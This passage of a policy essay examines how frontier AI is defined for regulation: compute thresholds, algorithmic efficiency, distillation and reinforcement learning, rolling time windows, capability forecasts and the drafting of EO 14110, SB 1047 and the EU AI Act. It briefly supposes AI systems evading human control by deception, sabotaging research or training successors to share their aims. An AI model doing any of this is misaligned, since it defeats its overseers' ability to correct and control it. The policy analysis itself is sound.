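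EU negotiators chose 10^25 a few weeks after Biden's order. They wanted to cover the best existing models, and the European Commission said the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that the EU combined its lower threshold with more extensive duties, including model evaluation.

Policymakers have used a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for two unrelated purposes. Biden's order applied it to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins. These models are much smaller than chatbots, and a narrow one could be dangerous at a size where a language model would be harmless. In 2025 the European Commission used the same number as a sign that a model is general-purpose. It reasoned that a model with a billion parameters needs roughly this much compute to train on a large amount of data. This is consistent with the formula,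 by which 10^23 FLOP would train such a model on about 17 trillion tokens.

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP mostly reflect which models existed in 2023. Nobody derived them from a measurement of danger, and there was no evidence that a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 rather than at 4 × 10^25. That was reasonable for a first attempt, but it left no particular reason to keep the same thresholds once training methods changed.

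### How many models the thresholds cover

In April 2025, about 30 public models had used more than 10^25 FLOP and two had used more than 10^26, according to estimates cited by Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast how those numbers would grow by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Estimated count, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
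| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning began with the total computation available for AI. They took two estimates of its annual growth from different sources, a factor of 3.4 and a factor of 6.3, and gave the lower one three times as much weight, which produced a growth factor of about 4.1. They assumed that 40% of the computation would go to training public models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. To divide this training compute among large and small models, they extended the pattern seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest one.

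The forecast is most sensitive to the share of all training compute that the largest run uses. If that share is half, at most two developers can carry out a run that size, but if it is 5%, up to twenty can. Kumar and Manning allowed for any share from 5% to 50%. Their database also covers only notable models, so they think their medians are more likely to be too low than too high, especially for models far smaller than the largest.

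A law could cover more or fewer models than the forecast suggests. European rules would not reach a model available only in China, for example, but they might apply to companies that modify somebody else's model. A threshold that moves with the largest training run would give regulators a steadier workload. In the same forecast, a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest training run.

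Anthropic's disclosure gives a reason to doubt the higher count. When a developer publishes no figures, such counts depend on outside estimates, and those had generally been too high for Claude. If companies also put a growing share of their chips into experiments instead of larger final runs, fewer models will cross 10^26 than Kumar and Manning expected. A reliable count for 2026 would require the developers' own figures.

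### How better methods move the threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C FLOP today will need C ÷ g^t after t years. The table shows how the requirement falls for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP at the start.

| Years later | Compute needed, sixfold improvement a year | Compute needed, threefold improvement a year |
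|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for the same capability falls below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. At the threefold rate, this takes about 25 months. After two years at the sixfold rate, a developer could match the 116-day run on 25,000 chips using about 700 chips for the same time. The cost would fall from $140 million to about $4 million, which many organisations could afford.

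The largest runs grow in the meantime. If they start at 10^26 and increase by a factor of 4.5 a year, they reach about 2 × 10^27 after two years. A regulator who still uses a threshold of 10^26 will then cover all of these larger runs, but will miss runs between 2.8 × 10^24 and 10^26 that match or exceed the capability that 10^26 originally stood for. Missing them matters if that capability was dangerous. If it was not, the drift is harmless until a more worrying capability can be reached below the threshold.

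The sixfold estimate comes from Ho and colleagues. An earlier study from 2024, involving some of the same researchers, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

The estimates disagree partly because the studies held different things constant. The 2024 estimate was about how well models predict text, while the sixfold one was about benchmark scores, which also rise when developers improve later stages of training. Text prediction and benchmark scores can improve at different speeds. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), METR found in November 2026 that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about four to ten times as fast as before since the start of the year, while gains in capability scores had not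 sped up as much.

The size of the run also matters, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might make a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Researchers would then measure a gain of 10% on small models and 300% on large ones.

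The table assumes the same rate at every scale, so its later rows probably exaggerate the drift. As the compute needed for a capability falls from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24, methods that work best in large runs become less helpful. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, in which case scale has little effect on their figures. A regulator should still prefer a rate measured near the threshold to one from small experiments.

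Efficiency also improves faster for a developer that follows others. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. A lab in second place can adopt methods the leader has proved, train on the leader's outputs and skip the leader's failed experiments. A threshold based on the compute the first developer needed may therefore be too high for the second, even if no further research takes place.

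### What a FLOP count misses

Regulators could deal with better pretraining by lowering the compute threshold every year or so, but Epoch AI thinks the larger problem is that training itself has changed. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute. Since then, developers have got more of their gains from other stages, which a simple total of training compute either underweights or leaves out.

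The usual total for training compute includes reinforcement learning but treats all FLOP alike. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on top of it. By Epoch's best guess, o1 used less than 10% more training compute, yet the score rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. Spending the same extra compute on pretraining would have made almost no difference. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when it answered, rather than from the extra training.

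A clearer example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used only a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. 机器之心 reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and 2025 had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

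Epoch AI found that compute for reinforcement learning was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. If it started at 10% of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every four months, it would match pretraining in about five months. Growth that fast has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of a company's budget. By then, though, two models trained with the same total compute could differ greatly in how it was split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and in what they can do.

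In **distillation**, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Most rules count only the student's training. Suppose the trillion-parameter model from earlier teaches a student with 100 billion parameters, using the same 15 trillion tokens. The teacher needs two operations per parameter to process each token, because it is not being trained.

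| What the regulator counts | Running total | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Also running the teacher on the text | 3.9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Also training the teacher | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The same student model can fall below both thresholds, between them or above both, depending on which compute is counted. Including the teacher's training compute in the student's total closes an obvious loophole. But if one teacher trains ten students, each student's total would include all of the teacher's compute, and even a tiny, weak student would count as a frontier model.

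Developers also use existing models to write training material, known as synthetic data, for new ones. In an extreme case, Microsoft's phi-4, producing this data took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. According to Epoch AI, the EU counts this work towards training compute, but Biden's order did not. Some kinds of synthetic data are hard to count under any rule. For the Chinese model Kimi K2, for example, developers used models to generate entire practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

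During reinforcement learning, a separate reward model often scores the answers, and its quality limits what the main model can learn. OpenAI's researchers credited much of their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to reward models and a "universal verifier". Current FLOP totals do not include the resources used to build such models.

**Tools and inference.** The training total also leaves out anything that improves a model after training. Claude Code gives a Claude model access to files and programming tools, and OpenAI's o3 does much better on some tests with tools than without. Longer thinking also uses very little compute compared with training. If a model with a trillion parameters writes ten million tokens on one problem, it uses about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the 9 × 10^25 FLOP used to train it. Adding this to a regulator's total would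 barely change it, even though the extra thinking might determine whether an attack succeeds.

Counting the compute from every training stage would not fix the measure. A FLOP of reinforcement learning may be worth many FLOP of pretraining, or very few if the underlying model is weak, and Epoch AI says that nobody yet understands how the stages interact. To weight the stages properly, a regulator would have to know how much each adds to capability, and a regulator who knew that could use capability directly.

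### Frontier models below 10^26

In October 2025 Epoch AI expected frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most training compute. Fourteen months later, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, which makes that expectation doubtful. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that many had used considerably less. backslashN, citing a clarification on social media, adds that the figures include reinforcement learning, so the totals are not low because later stages of training were left out.

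Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He also suggested that a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not slow its own research. 机器之心 reports that he still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total stock of chips may therefore be a better guide to its prospects than the size of any one run.

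Used alone, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have exempted most of one leading developer's models in a year when that developer was setting records. It can also treat equally capable models differently. If an efficient company reaches some level of capability with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and a less efficient rival needs 2 × 10^26, the threshold covers only the rival's model, so coverage depends as much on inefficient training as on danger.

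The threshold may still cover the strongest models. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that improvements since then have cut the compute needed by roughly a factor of three. If so, a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5 today, and more to match Fable 5.2. He expects Anthropic's next large run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Kaplan's forecast is about what a developer could do, and a company with enough chips may well choose to train a larger model.

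But that leaves almost no margin. Another threefold efficiency improvement, which could take only a year, would cut the compute needed to train a model like Fable 5 to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* reports that Anthropic proposed a lower threshold of 10^25 in June 2026, combined with a test of company size. Suppose one of Anthropic's frontier models used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the lower threshold, the same capability would stay covered for about 11 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 18 months if it improves threefold. The change would help, but regulators would have to revise the threshold almost every year.

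### Compute as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned the whole approach in 2024. She argued, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler answer that a first filter does not have to measure danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* approves of Biden's order and the EU's AI Act for using compute mainly as such a filter.

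This convincingly answers the first half of Hooker's criticism. Airport scanners stop many harmless bags, which is acceptable because somebody then looks inside, and similarly the developer of a large but harmless model only has to do some testing and paperwork. The reply is less convincing on the problem of thresholds becoming obsolete. A first filter has to catch nearly every model that matters, because nobody will examine the ones it lets through, and a threshold of 10^26 no longer does that.

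Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 seems to increase the number of models regulators must examine by a smaller factor than it used to. In April 2025, it would have raised the number from two to about 30. In Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028, it only doubles the number, from 81 to 165. If regulators have to build enough capacity for 81 models anyway, the case for the higher threshold is fairly weak. Small specialised models, such as those for biology, would still need a separate rule, because any general threshold low enough to cover them would also cover ordinary commercial software.

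A compute threshold also applies to a large model whatever its abilities, including those nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, gives the best evidence that models gain unexpected abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning well at about 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. Nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which loss.

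Pachocki expects further abilities to emerge at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and writes that "we may not be testing for them today". If a regulator tested new models only for help with biological weapons, hacking and escape from human control, a model with an unexpected ability to manipulate financial markets would pass. Under a compute threshold, its developer would still have to protect the model from theft, monitor how people use it and report serious incidents, even if nobody had predicted that ability.

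He makes this case for loss rather than FLOP, but companies measure loss on their own texts, so a lower loss doesn't show that one company's model is better than another's. For example, according to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's private code, while Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's chosen data. FLOP are easier to compare across companies.

The argument from unknown dangers is a good reason to attach general precautions to compute, but it depends on surprising abilities appearing first in large training runs. If reinforcement learning on a modest model can also produce them, as the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 suggests, the threshold must be well below the largest runs to be of much use.

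## Dates and rolling time windows

A compute threshold needs revising almost every year, because better methods keep changing what a given amount of computation can achieve. Tying the definition to time looks like an easy way out. People do this in four ways and often run them together:

- a deadline in a forecast, such as "by 2070";
- a fixed reference point, such as "more powerful than GPT-4";
- a rolling window, such as "within a year of the best model";
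- a minimum age that a model must reach before anyone may use it for some purpose.

### Deadlines in forecasts

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI covers the period up to 2070. A deadline like this lets people check a forecast and compare it with others. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would become feasible by 2070. If that were certain and his other probabilities stayed the same, his overall risk estimate would rise from about 5% to about 8%, so doubt about timing accounts for only a modest part of the low figure.

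A date fails as a definition because it leaves open what systems will exist by then. The best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. By mid-2030, the horizon will reach one working year if it doubles every seven months, or nearly 60 working years if it doubles every 3.6 months. The larger number is not a literal forecast, but two analysts who both write about "the AI of 2030" could have systems this different in mind.

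### Fixed reference points

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 had been released about a week earlier, and people could try it themselves. Using it as the threshold meant the signatories did not have to agree on what AGI is or how much computation is dangerous. But a lab could not reliably tell whether the pause applied to a run it was planning, because it could not compare a model with GPT-4 before training it, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute.

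Over time, more models pass any fixed reference point. The original GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the ECI, and by the end of 2025 Epoch AI listed 75 models with higher scores. One was phi-4, a small Microsoft model that anyone can download. This hardly matters for a six-month pause, but a permanent rule with the same wording would now cover cheap models in everyday use. Covering them would be right if GPT-4's level of ability were dangerous, however common it became. But the letter used GPT-4 as its reference point because it was the best model available, and experience since then suggests that its level was not especially dangerous.

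The reference must also include a version, because OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores 121.9 and its April 2024 version scores 127.3. Even for the March 2023 original, the uncertainty interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7, so the index is too imprecise to show whether a close rival such as Claude 3 Opus, at 126.6, was more powerful.

An early version of SB 1047, a California bill, covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Because the bill specified the year, it would still have applied if better methods let a model reach the same performance with far less computation in 2026. However, no known model had used 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2024, so evaluators would have had to compare new models with a hypothetical one.

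### Rolling windows

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier systems as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum similarly calls a general-purpose model "frontier" if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. Neither definition contains a number that needs updating. Both also direct scarce auditors to the newest models, whose risks people understand least.

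However, the number of models covered can change abruptly. Readers can use Epoch AI's table to calculate which models the audit definition would have covered on past dates, if "no more than a year behind" means at least as good as the best model from a year earlier.

| Date | Best score a year earlier | Best score on the day | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2024 | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 126.6 (Claude 3 Opus) | 2 |
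| 16 December 2025 | 136.4 (o1-mini) | 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 45 |
| 17 December 2025 | 142.3 (o1) | 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 26 |

In March 2024 the window was less than one point wide, because nobody had improved much on GPT-4 in a year. By December 2025 progress was faster and many more companies were competing, so the window was far wider and held many more models. Then 20 models dropped out overnight, because exactly a year had passed since OpenAI released o1. These included DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that was less than three months old. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed in by 0.02 points, although the scores are uncertain by several points.

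None of the 20 models had become less dangerous that day. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. An old model's hacking skill probably loses some of its value as defenders use newer models to fix the flaws it can exploit, but its knowledge of pathogens does not. A rolling window is therefore a particularly bad way to define which models need safeguards against biological misuse.

Rolling windows also give misleading results when progress stops. A year into a complete halt, every leading model would have been in use for at least twelve months, so the Forum's rule would cover only the model, if any, that outperformed all the others. The audit definition would cover more models as slower companies caught up. Neither result would reflect a change in danger, so a pause agreement should not use a rolling window to define which systems it restricts.

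### A minimum age before use

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could still train and sell a newer model, but could not use it to build the next one until the nine months had passed.

The nine-month delay creates a larger capability gap when progress is faster. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 5.7-fold in nine months, so a company whose newest model has a horizon of 27 hours would have to do its research with a model whose horizon is just under five hours. With a doubling time of seven months, it could use one with a horizon of about 11 hours. The AI Futures Project considers this a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to impose little burden.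 The rule would also limit the speed of such self-improvement. If each generation has to wait nine months before helping to build the next, AI can produce at most four generations in three years.

The proposal also delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The public would probably get new models before companies used them in their own research, which gives society more time to react.

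Age is still a poor guide to safety. If a company catches a model trying to pass on its own aims, the sensible response is to stop using it, but the rule would allow the company to use it for research after nine months. The AI Futures Project accepts this criticism and would prefer good assessments of each company's risk, although it thinks those would be harder to carry out and easier for a hostile government to abuse. Auditors would also have to decide which activities count as AI research and when a model "finished training". Companies will put off useful fixes if every small update restarts the clock, but if updates never restart it, they can keep improving a model that still counts as old.

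A fixed capability limit would avoid some of these problems. The AI Futures Project considers one, but thinks a single country could maintain it only if it were fairly high. It estimates that Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up if American ones stopped.

### From a capability to a date

Someone who has defined advanced AI by capability can estimate when it will arrive by extending a trend. If *h* is today's time horizon, *H* is the target and *d* is the doubling time, then:

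months until arrival = d × log₂(H ÷ h)

A working month is about 167 hours, and a working year is 2,000. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes about 2.6 doublings, and going from 27 to 2,000 takes about 6.2. Kinniment and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, while METR's older estimate was seven months.

The last row of the table uses tasks from OpenAI's own research instead of benchmarks. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, which implies a doubling time of about five months. The estimate is rough because it rests on only two ranges of task length.

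| Starting horizon | Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 22 months (October 2028) |
| 27 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | 18 months (June 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| 2 hours 15 minutes, October 2026 | 5 months | 31 months (May 2029) | 49 months (late 2030) |

The calculation assumes that the trend continues, that the starting point is right, and that an hour of human work means the same thing at every task length. It also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and that success half the time is enough.

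The starting point may matter less than it seems. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, such an error would move the arrival date by about four months. Switching from benchmarks to OpenAI's own tasks makes a much larger difference.

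The assumption about hours is harder to check. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which is reassuring for the table. But few tasks near 167 hours exist to test whether this continues.

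A small change in the target can also move the forecast date. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) lowered his estimate of the horizon needed for full automation of coding from three years of work to one, at 80% success. With his four-month doubling time, that change alone brought the date forward by about six months.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) shows how quickly such a calculation can go out of date. It assumed a doubling time of 170 days and projected 80% success on month-long tasks four years later, in 2029. The same number of doublings at 3.6 months each would take about two and a half years, ending in early 2028.

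### Whether progress has sped up

The choice between 3.6 and seven months depends on whether the recent pace will last. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speed-up on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to past results, from a straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well each predicted the results of later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures, which were the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. The best description was one line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for models that reason at length before answering. Several other curves did nearly as well, so the data could not show whether progress had moved to a faster but steady pace or was still accelerating.

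The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no change. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not specially trained them for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

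A further increase may have begun in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research caused about 80% of the increase. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, including results for three models better than any available to the public.

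Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The pattern is also much weaker in public models. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump and the pace is otherwise unchanged. METR's time-horizon data fit that argument. After the January 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and the estimate was the same in November. The post had expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used up a large share of computing budgets, but METR's figures showed no sign of a slowdown as of November.

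Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the cause of Anthropic's faster progress more than the progress itself. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, one model of AI research predicts progress 1.24 times as fast, even without extra help from AI. Earlier explanations had assumed that AI made each researcher about seven times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that a company with that speed-up would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

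This is a strong objection to the 80% figure, and it affects how far ahead anyone should extend the trend. If AI is causing the acceleration, each better model should speed up work on the next, and even the 3.6-month row may give dates that are too late. If the acceleration comes from companies spending more on computing power, it will fade when their budgets stop growing so fast. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found both faster progress and a rising price for each unit of it, which fits the spending explanation better.

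Naam argues that extrapolations from benchmarks are increasingly wrong about real work. At 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted. This is compatible with the five-month estimate above, which is for 50% success. The length of tasks that agents can complete half the time may be growing much faster than the length they can complete reliably. An analyst worried about an AI that can work for weeks without mistakes should therefore expect it later than the table suggests.

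### Giving a date as a distribution

Even an uncertain date for a capability is useful, because governments need time to train inspectors and pass laws, and companies need time to secure their models, before it arrives. A good forecast names a capability and gives the probability that it will arrive by each of several dates, along with any conditions the forecast depends on. Advanced AI is still defined by the capability, so if the forecast is wrong, only the date has to change.

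Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, come close to this form. They forecast when AI will reach the level of a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

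Forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date is the median from the full model, using only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. The latest comes from extending a trend in how much faster staff say they work with AI.

These forecasts have changed considerably. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, the AI Futures Project reported little change and somewhat more confidence. Three months later, METR's estimate implied an acceleration that had less than a 4% chance under even the project's most aggressive forecast. Lifland and colleagues openly acknowledged this miss, but it suggests that their earlier distributions were too narrow, and the new ones may also be too narrow.

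thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli is more sceptical about AI that beats experts at everything. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research does not show that it can then master fields where data is slow to collect, and METR's study did not examine that step. The objection is a good reason to trust the forecast for AI research more than the one for all expert work. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was more cautious still, with a median of 2050 for its own strict definition of AGI.

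An analyst can turn the table of extrapolations into a probability distribution. Suppose the capability is "completes half of the month-long research tasks that a lab's staff give it". The first two rows apply if benchmark results carry over to real work, and the third applies if they do not. The analyst might give the three rows probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%, and leave 10% for a later date or never. The probability of reaching the capability would then be 40% by the end of 2027, 70% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2029.

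Suppose a company needs 18 months to make its models hard to steal and starts in December 2026. It will finish in June 2028, the median date in this forecast. The full distribution shows a 40% chance that the capability will arrive about nine months before the security is ready, though managers who saw only the median might think they would finish just in time. It also shows a 30% chance that the company will have most of a year or more to spare, so relying on emergency measures that it could sustain for only a few months would be a bad plan too.

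## Legal definitions that combine compute, capability and company size

A law has to specify which companies it covers, whereas a forecaster can give probabilities for several dates. Compute, capability and date each fail in different cases, so drafters usually combine measures, often adding a test of the model's cost or its developer's size. CSIS compared the main frameworks and found that they broadly agree on methods for governing frontier AI, such as risk assessments and published safety plans, but differ on what the rules should cover. The wording can matter as much as the numbers. Two bills with the same 10^26 FLOP threshold can cover very different models if one joins it to another test with "or" and the other uses "and".

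### A capability definition with a compute placeholder

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, defined a "dual-use foundation model" twice. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes both versions. The first was mainly about capability. A model had to:

- learn from broad data, generally by self-supervision (finding patterns in raw text without human labels);
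- contain at least tens of billions of parameters;
- be useful in a wide range of contexts;
- perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did.

The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model with the underlying ability still counted even if its safeguards made it refuse dangerous requests.

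A developer would struggle to apply this definition before training, and two honest evaluators might disagree about it afterwards. The order therefore required the Department of Commerce to write, and keep updating, technical conditions that determined who had to report to the government. Until it did, the interim threshold was more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, or more than 10^23 FLOP for a model trained mainly on biological sequences.

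The placeholder and the capability definition covered different models. When a law contains both a broad statement of purpose and a working test, the test decides who has duties, and here the test was the placeholder. A company that trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three trillion tokens of DNA, using about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, would have had to report it, even though the model was too small and too specialised for the capability definition. If another company used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a general model that turned out to be highly capable at hacking, the model would have fitted the capability definition closely, but the company would not have had to report it.

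### "Or" and "and" in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, joined its criteria with "or" in one draft and "and" in another. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, *or* if its training compute was large enough that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained with that much in 2024. The bill would have used common benchmarks to compare performance.

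Critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly removed the performance test. The final version covered a model if its training both took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

Adding a test with "or" can only widen a definition, and adding one with "and" can only narrow it. Neither addition changed much at first. At the price assumed earlier, $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and passes the cost test anyway. The two versions move apart as technology improves:

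"or" version: lowest compute covered = 10^26 ÷ g^t

"and" version: lowest compute covered = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ p)

Here g is the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency, t is the number of years since 2024, and p is the price of one FLOP. The table assumes that efficiency improves threefold a year and that prices fall by 30% a year.

| Years after 2024 | May version ("or") | Final version ("and") |
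|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

After three years, the final version's threshold is more than 50 times the May version's. The May version was meant to cover capable models that need little compute, while the final version was meant to avoid burdening developers of cheap models that need a lot. So far the May version's concern has mattered more, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, needed less than 10^26 FLOP. But the May version was vaguer. It named no benchmark and did not define "similar" performance, so a developer near the threshold could not have been sure whether the law applied.

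The final version would have let a state agency replace the FLOP numbers from January 2027, but the statute fixed the dollar figures, which would have limited the agency's power to cover smaller runs. If the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the law still would not have covered a run of that size, which costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, far below the $100 million floor. The effective threshold would have fallen only to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount of compute that $100 million buys at that price.

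### The European presumption

The EU AI Act treats compute as evidence of capability. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

Above 10^25 FLOP, the presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a company can contest the classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it does not present a systemic risk. Below that threshold, the Commission has to show that a model presents such a risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

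Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* sets out the criteria for designating a model, including its number of parameters, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. A model of middling ability with a very large number of users could therefore qualify, which makes sense for a law that also covers large-scale effects on society.

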